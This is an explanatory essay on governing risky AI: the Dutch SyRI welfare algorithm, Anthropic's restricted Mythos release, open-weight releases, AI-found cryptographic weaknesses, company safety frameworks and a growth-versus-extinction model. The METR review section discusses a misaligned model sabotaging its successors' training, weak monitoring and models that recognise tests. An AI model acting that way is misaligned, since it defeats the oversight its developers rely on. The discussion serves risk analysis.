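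One reply is that the people affected had not consented. Appelman and colleagues cite a 2020 recommendation in which the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the human rights convention, warns that algorithms in public services carry a higher risk because people may be unable to opt out. Somebody in Rotterdam who needed benefits could hardly refuse to let the government hold their records. But nobody consents individually to taxes or speed cameras either, so a lack of individual consent can't by itself rule out a system. In a democracy, Parliament is supposed to consent on people's behalf after considering the arguments. It barely did so for SyRI, passing the law without debate even though both the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had criticised the plan.

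The uneven distribution of the harm is a better reason for concern. Any money SyRI saved would have been shared among all taxpayers, while its errors fell on residents of a few poor districts. The coalition also argued that searching only those districts would turn up more irregularities there and so seem to confirm their bad reputation.

Errors also do more damage to people who have little. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that a risk model from that scandal had also flagged addresses for neighbourhood projects under the steering group that advised on SyRI. A calculation that counts every mistaken accusation as a €2,000 loss understates the harm to a family that loses its home because of one.

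In SyRI's case the reply is stronger than the objection, because there was so little evidence of benefits to lose. The objection would be stronger against blocking a medical system that patients could refuse, and whose benefits and errors would both affect them. It is also stronger against an outright ban than against the Dutch judgment, which left the government free to try again with a better law. To justify a ban, legislators need good reason to think that abuse is likely and that case-by-case checks would miss it, so that preventing it is worth giving up even the good uses.

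If humanity lost control of frontier AI, the developers would suffer along with everyone else, so the harm would be less concentrated than SyRI's. But consent is a bigger problem, because most of the people at risk live in countries whose parliaments have no say over the companies building the models.

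## Claude Mythos Preview: releasing a dangerous capability to a few

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software that contains such flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to everyone, but gave these organisations access so that they could start fixing the flaws.

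### What the model could do, and who received it

Anthropic reported in its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had used the model for a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had survived for 16 years in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also worked out how to exploit many of the flaws, which a criminal would have to do before using them in an attack.

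Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. It would therefore have been hard to remove the hacking ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. The alternative was to add safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests, but an engineer testing a hospital's network and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same thing. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

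A smaller group had tried the model before the launch. An Anthropic employee said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the group's feedback was "overwhelmingly clear", and the company then chose a restricted release, which it named Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

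### The head start as a sum

Anthropic didn't publish a calculation, but its reasoning can be written as one. Suppose rivals will match the model after T months. Until then, a restricted release prevents H dollars of harm a month that attackers would have done with the model, and withholds B dollars of benefits a month from everybody outside the programme. Once rivals catch up, attackers find fewer flaws left to exploit, which saves a further S dollars. Then

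net gain = T × (H − B) + S

Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate. If an open release had raised that by 5 percent, H would be about $2 billion a month. If B is $500 million and rivals need six months, the restriction gains $9 billion plus S. All of these figures except the $500 billion are invented. If an open release would have helped defenders as much as attackers, H would be zero, and the restriction would cost $3 billion and be worthwhile only if the early repairs saved more than that.

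There is good reason to think H was above zero at first, because an attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and persuade millions of people to install it. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more than attackers from such models in the long run, because developers can remove flaws before they publish their software, but removing flaws before publication doesn't protect software already in use.

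Restricting access also withheld real benefits. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. The programme had room for about 200. A small hospital outside the programme benefited if its software supplier was in it, but couldn't use the model to check its own network. People who wanted the model for work unrelated to security got no access to it.

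### What the partners found and fixed

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades, in their own software. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model.

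Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published its progress.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, to May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 530 |
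| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 14 percent of the serious flaws they knew about. For flaws of all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 percent. Some of the delay was normal, since the industry allows 90 days for a repair and many reports were weeks old. But the volunteer maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

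Anthropic's customers did much better with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. They used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they were repairing their own code and many of the flaws may have been minor. Still, it suggests that many defenders needed more people to make repairs rather than a better tool for finding flaws. If so, withholding Mythos Preview harmed them less than it seemed to, but the head start was also less useful, because unrepaired flaws remain when rivals catch up.

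The security technologist Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined the project's public ledger after five months. It found AI tools very useful for discovering flaws, but the ledger contained many discrepancies and Anthropic had updated it only twice. Anthropic has a good reason to hide unpatched flaws, but that doesn't justify keeping poor records of fixed ones. Outsiders need accurate records to judge whether the restriction was worthwhile.

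### How long the lead lasted

Schneier also denied that Mythos had much of a lead, writing that the belief that it found flaws better than other models was "just not true". Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but maintained that they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. The evidence for a lead is better for exploiting flaws than for finding them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Exploitation also matters more for marginal risk, because a criminal gains little from a flaw without a way to use it.

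On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers to power, water and healthcare systems. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was faster, announcing on September 1, less than five months after Glasswing launched, that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, much as Anthropic had done.

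Defenders still weren't ready in late August. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter that month in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

By then Anthropic had released its next model in two forms, described in its system card, the safety report published with the model. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both under export controls, and later let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who passed its checks.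 Anthropic still limits its newest Mythos model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but charges about two-thirds less for the same amount of input text than it did for Mythos Preview.

Selling one model in two forms makes B much smaller, since the public gets nearly everything except the dangerous skills. H then depends on whether the safeguards work, which now matters even for Anthropic's ordinary products. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off, and the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent. Anyone who got around the safeguards on Opus 5.5 would have roughly the ability that Anthropic was still reserving for vetted users.

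### GPT-2, and models that nobody can recall

OpenAI had released a model, GPT-2, in stages in 2019. GPT-2 could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. When OpenAI announced it in February, it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

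Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, at an estimated cost of about $50,000 in computing. After that, the marginal risk of OpenAI's final release was close to zero. The risk had probably been modest from the start, since people could already write fake news cheaply by hand. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. But few people lost much by waiting nine months, because the model often wandered off the subject.

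Anthropic never published the weights of Mythos Preview, so it can still strengthen the safeguards or cut off a customer who misuses a Mythos model. OpenAI could not undo any stage of GPT-2's release, because it published weights each time. The government's suspension of Mythos 5 worked only because people had to use the model through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot made the opposite choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, publishing the model's weights on November 4, 2026. To limit misuse, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the 57.5 points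 the new model would otherwise have gained. A likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

One advantage of leaving material out of training, rather than adding a safeguard afterwards, is that users have no filter to switch off. But people who have the weights can train the model further on whatever material they like.

The better baseline for judging K3.1 Pro's marginal risk is the strongest model that a criminal could already run in private. K3.1 Pro adds little risk compared with Astra or Mythos 5.2, but criminals can't freely use those models because their makers vet customers, block dangerous requests and monitor use. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reported that K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an independent index of general ability, so there may have been no equal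 substitute. The added risk over this baseline could therefore be large, although nobody knows how many extra break-ins correspond to 48 points on a test.

The same baseline increases the benefit. A small company that Anthropic would never get round to vetting can run K3.1 Pro on its own machines and search its own code for vulnerabilities. This is a serious argument for open weights, and it gets stronger once the most important software has been patched. It doesn't show that the weights had to be published in November, since waiting a few months would only have delayed the benefits by that long. The argument for waiting would weaken quickly if another company were about to publish a similar model, as happened with GPT-2.

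### Encryption, and the request to stop looking

Serious software flaws take about two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic, but a flaw in the mathematics of encryption takes far longer to fix because every system that relies on that mathematics needs a replacement. Encryption protects bank logins and private messages with mathematical problems that are supposed to be impractical for computers to solve. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

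Mythos Preview was also good at this kind of mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped designers at little risk. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing was ideal because engineers were still choosing the new methods.

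The discoveries that became public in December were more serious. On December 2 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The next day *The New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Faisal also relays a report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff in November to stop using its AI on such problems, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

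In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The post-quantum standards were unaffected, and both companies planned to move their systems to them by mid-2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. They announced no pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

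Accounts still conflict about what the government wanted and what the companies did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether every laboratory had complied. VandeHei wrote that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for such research and a first look at the findings. On December 8 the agency disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

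The day before the joint statement, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports caution about publishing discoveries, including telling governments first and giving engineers time to make repairs, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others without that interest reached a similar view. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian called it unwise to tell the laboratories to stop and predicted that it wouldn't work in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026).

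Her argument is convincing against a general ban. The weaknesses existed before anyone found them, and a foreign agency with a good enough model could find them too. It is less convincing about theft, because working out an attack in full creates something that could be stolen from a company's computers. Defenders also don't need the finished attack, since engineers have reason enough to replace a cipher once a laboratory has shown that it is weaker than people thought. Perfecting the attack after that adds much more to the danger than to the defence. Tests of the post-quantum standards are different, because the whole world is about to depend on those standards, and it is far better to find a weakness before the move than after it.

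A narrow pause on developing attacks against the old ciphers therefore seems defensible, provided that researchers can still test the new ones and the pause ends once the most important systems have switched to them. The NSA is a poor choice to run the pause alone, because it breaks codes and so has its own reasons to keep the weaknesses secret. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about them.

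## Company safety frameworks: setting in advance when to stop

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview only after it had seen what the model could do. By that stage a company has paid for the training, and its rivals may be about to release something similar, so it has a strong incentive to decide that the danger is tolerable. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have tried to settle part of the decision beforehand by publishing frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for each.

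### Agreeing on a trigger

These frameworks are built from if-then commitments. In the form described by Karnofsky (2024), a company promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. The capability might be helping a science graduate make a biological weapon. The safeguards might be filters that block such requests and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano, the British government and METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, among others. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.)

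A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) presents the approach as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing technology unnecessarily. The approach is attractive because people who disagree about the risk can accept the same rule. Suppose the safeguards would take six months to build. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that the next model will have the capability expects the promise to cause a delay of only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent expects a delay of 3.6 months, but also thinks the delay will probably be needed.

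They do have to agree on how reliable the test is. A sceptic who expects false alarms will expect to lose far more than nine days, and a worried person gains little from a test that would miss the capability. They also have to believe that the company will keep its word when the delay is expensive. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

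### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. ASL-2 and ASL-3 were fairly detailed, but Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would reach them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, the company would "pause the development and deployment process" if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

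The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the standard in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

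Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests were ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and this uncertainty weakened its case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards planned for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

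The main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

After readers asked about the new wording, Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification doesn't replace the original promise, which was useful because it applied even when Anthropic would have preferred to continue. An appendix does contain commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its rivals are following the same recommendations.

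Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Competition is a reasonable argument for dropping such commitments when rivals are close behind and care less about safety. The argument is weaker for a company with a clear lead, which could use some of that lead to work on safeguards and still be ahead. Anthropic could have kept its commitments for times when it had a clear lead and dropped them only for times when less careful rivals were close behind.

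### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, uses two main capability levels in its April 2025 version. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

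The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This approach measures marginal risk against a competitor. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one lowers the standard for all. OpenAI's requirement to announce any change is still an advantage over Anthropic's revision, because outsiders would learn when OpenAI had stopped following the original rule and could dispute its reasons.

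### What happened at the thresholds in 2026

Both companies had to apply their frameworks to models that were close to a threshold or past it.

| Model | Threshold | Company's judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Treated as reached | ASL-3 protections |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed | No additional protections required |
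| GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Reached | Stronger safeguards, and limits on the most advanced cyber uses |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | "Critical" in cybersecurity | Reached | The same level of requirements |

Anthropic's lower biology threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached this threshold. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for classifiers, rewards for finding ways around them, exemptions for trusted users, and protection of the model's weights.

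The evidence that models give this much help is mixed. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but knowing the theory isn't enough to succeed in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices real laboratory work and found that AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models they tested were already out of date when the results appeared, a problem with such trials that Anthropic also complains about. Anthropic has chosen to apply the safeguards without waiting for proof. That seems right, because the filters inconvenience most users very little, and a false alarm that blocks some legitimate biology questions does much less harm than one that stops a whole model.

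A safeguard can fail even when a company has correctly decided that it needs one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a security blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers, then raised its estimate of the risk for that period.

A model crosses the higher threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit, and produce a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed this threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

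Under its own plan, Anthropic would have extended its existing protections to more uses and drafted recommendations for policymakers if Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. The industry-wide recommendation is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or to misuse stolen weights. The original policy required a company that hadn't met its required standard to pause, but the current one lets it release the model and describe the gap in its next report.

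OpenAI's decision came sooner after its tests. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. It confirmed the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, the day of the model's general release and 27 days after the warning. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

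The new protections included stricter isolation, monitoring and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The first testers had access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to other defenders later. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, received the same rating.

The UK AI Security Institute tested both models for *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). The models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute still concluded that the results supported the Critical rating.

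The institute switched off the safeguards for these tests, so the results confirm that OpenAI needed strong protections but don't show whether it had them. OpenAI deserves credit for giving its own product the worst rating on its scale, though this was easier because the rating didn't prevent a release. A company will be more reluctant to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means giving up a year's sales.

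### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has relied less on fixed levels and more on written arguments that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers several ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe. One is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. For example, a misaligned model used in Anthropic's own research might sabotage the training of its successors. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

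It argued that the models probably couldn't do much serious harm in secret, and that they were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that showed up in most situations but had gone unnoticed. It also argued that if they were misaligned only in certain situations, monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought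 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and has since promised outside evaluators deeper access. Anthropic's policy accepts a safety argument based on a model's limited capabilities while the risk is merely plausible. But that argument weakens as the models improve, and if METR is right, Anthropic doesn't yet have a good one to replace it.

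### A threshold nobody could place

It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, can be met if the pace of AI progress doubles, but only if AI doing the research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double pace brings the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

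In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

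METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also studied the company's progress up to October, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase in speed to AI, though they were quite uncertain about this share.

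The range is so wide that, with a threshold of 2, the decision depends on who interprets the evidence. Readers can't easily check that interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, since faster AI development is the danger in question, but it is also commercially convenient for Anthropic.

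### Companies that mark their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety rules, run most of the tests and decide whether their products pass. A strict result would cost them money. Outside reviewers have reduced this conflict of interest and have been willing to disagree with the companies. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can now request external reviews and must approve the choice of reviewers. California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish their frameworks.

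None of this gives a reviewer the power to stop a release. METR could find a report inadequate and Anthropic could release the model anyway, with some damage to its reputation. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best if third parties decided which safety arguments are good enough for every relevant developer.

The companies can also change the rules. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that one round of tests had been three days late and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It revised the threshold for novel biological weapons on May 26, 2026, two weeks before METR published its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

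Companies need to make some changes to their safety policies, because the people who wrote the first ones were guessing about models several generations away, and a rule that nobody could correct would soon trigger on the wrong things. The timing of the changes is more open to criticism than the changes themselves. A company could avoid much of the suspicion about timing by applying each revision only to models whose training began after it, unless the revision made the rule stricter.

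### What a delay would cost

The frameworks describe dangers in detail but rarely estimate the benefits of releasing a model. Anthropic's policy does say that its risk reports will explain whether the benefits justify the risks. According to Mowshowitz's outline in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. That is a different matter from whether the world gains more by having a particular model now or in six months.

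For cheap safeguards the omission hardly matters, since nobody needs a precise estimate of benefits to justify a filter that most users never notice. It matters a great deal when the safeguards aren't ready and the choice is between delay and danger. Let b be the benefits lost per month, d the delay in months, L the loss from a catastrophe and Δp the amount by which the delay reduces its probability. The delay is worthwhile if

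Δp × L > d × b

Suppose, for illustration, that a model provides $1 billion of benefits a month and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A six-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the benefits were $10 billion a month, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 6 points. A company that has no estimate of the monthly benefits can't say how long a delay its own thresholds would justify.

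### Tests that miss a jump

An if-then commitment is useful only if the test gives warning in time. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

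To deal with this, Anthropic's first policy required a safety buffer, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer, but considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly. Its August 2026 report listed sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

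Test results can change suddenly. On the British institute's simulated network, one generation of OpenAI's models never succeeded and the next always did. This may be partly because an attack needs many steps to go right. If an attack has 20 steps and a model completes each one 80 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 1 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 82 percent. Testers who measure each step would see the danger approaching much earlier than those who record only whether the whole attack worked.

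Another response is for a company to act when it can't rule out the capability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, instead of waiting for proof that the model has it. This protects better against missed dangers, and works well when the safeguard is a filter or a restriction on access. But as models pass more of the available tests, companies will be able to rule out less and less. If the required response were a pause, this rule could stop development until someone invented better tests, whether or not the models were dangerous.

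## Jones's model: economic growth against the risk of extinction

Companies' safety frameworks rarely estimate the benefits of AI. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones put those benefits and the risk of extinction into one equation. He asked when society should continue with rapid AI progress and when it should stop, if AI could make people far richer but might also kill everyone. Nobody can measure some of the inputs, so he aimed to find out which assumptions matter most rather than to give an exact answer.

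### When to switch the AI off

The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), begins with an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g. Running the AI also carries a hazard δ, which is the chance per year that it kills everyone, given that it hasn't done so yet. Society chooses only T, the number of years to run it. Consumption rises from its present level c₀ to c₀ × exp(gT), and humanity survives with probability exp(−δT). Write u(c) for the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consuming c, and count death as zero. Society should then choose the T that maximises

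exp(−δT) × u(c₀ × exp(gT))

To simplify the calculation, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors consume the new amount forever. Under these assumptions, the best T does not depend on the size of the population or the weight given to the future.

Running the AI for one more year brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), the utility of a little more consumption. At the best stopping point the loss and the gain are equal, so δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or

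u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. US agencies value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life, which is about six times the annual consumption per person of about $40,000.

Suppose that g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, so the right side is 10. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent in every future year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, each of which is worth six times what a person consumes in it. The gain is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.06, so society should continue developing AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. Once a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in it, the gain no longer exceeds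 the expected loss, and society should stop.

If the hazard were 2 percent, the right side would be 5, already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. The break-even hazard is about 1.7 percent. Jones describes his values of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up".

### What another dollar is worth

How soon the stopping point arrives depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If present consumption counts as 1 and a year of life is worth 6 today, its value at consumption c is

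6 + ln(c) for γ = 1

7c − 1 for γ = 2

6.5c² − 0.5 for γ = 3

Setting each expression equal to 10 gives the level of consumption at which to stop. For logarithmic utility, ln(c) must reach 4, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 percent. For γ = 2, c only has to reach 11/7. Jones reports the same results.

| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
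|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

The logarithmic result is also very sensitive to the assumed hazard. At a hazard of 1.5 percent, the best running time drops from 40 years to less than 7, and at 2 percent it is zero.

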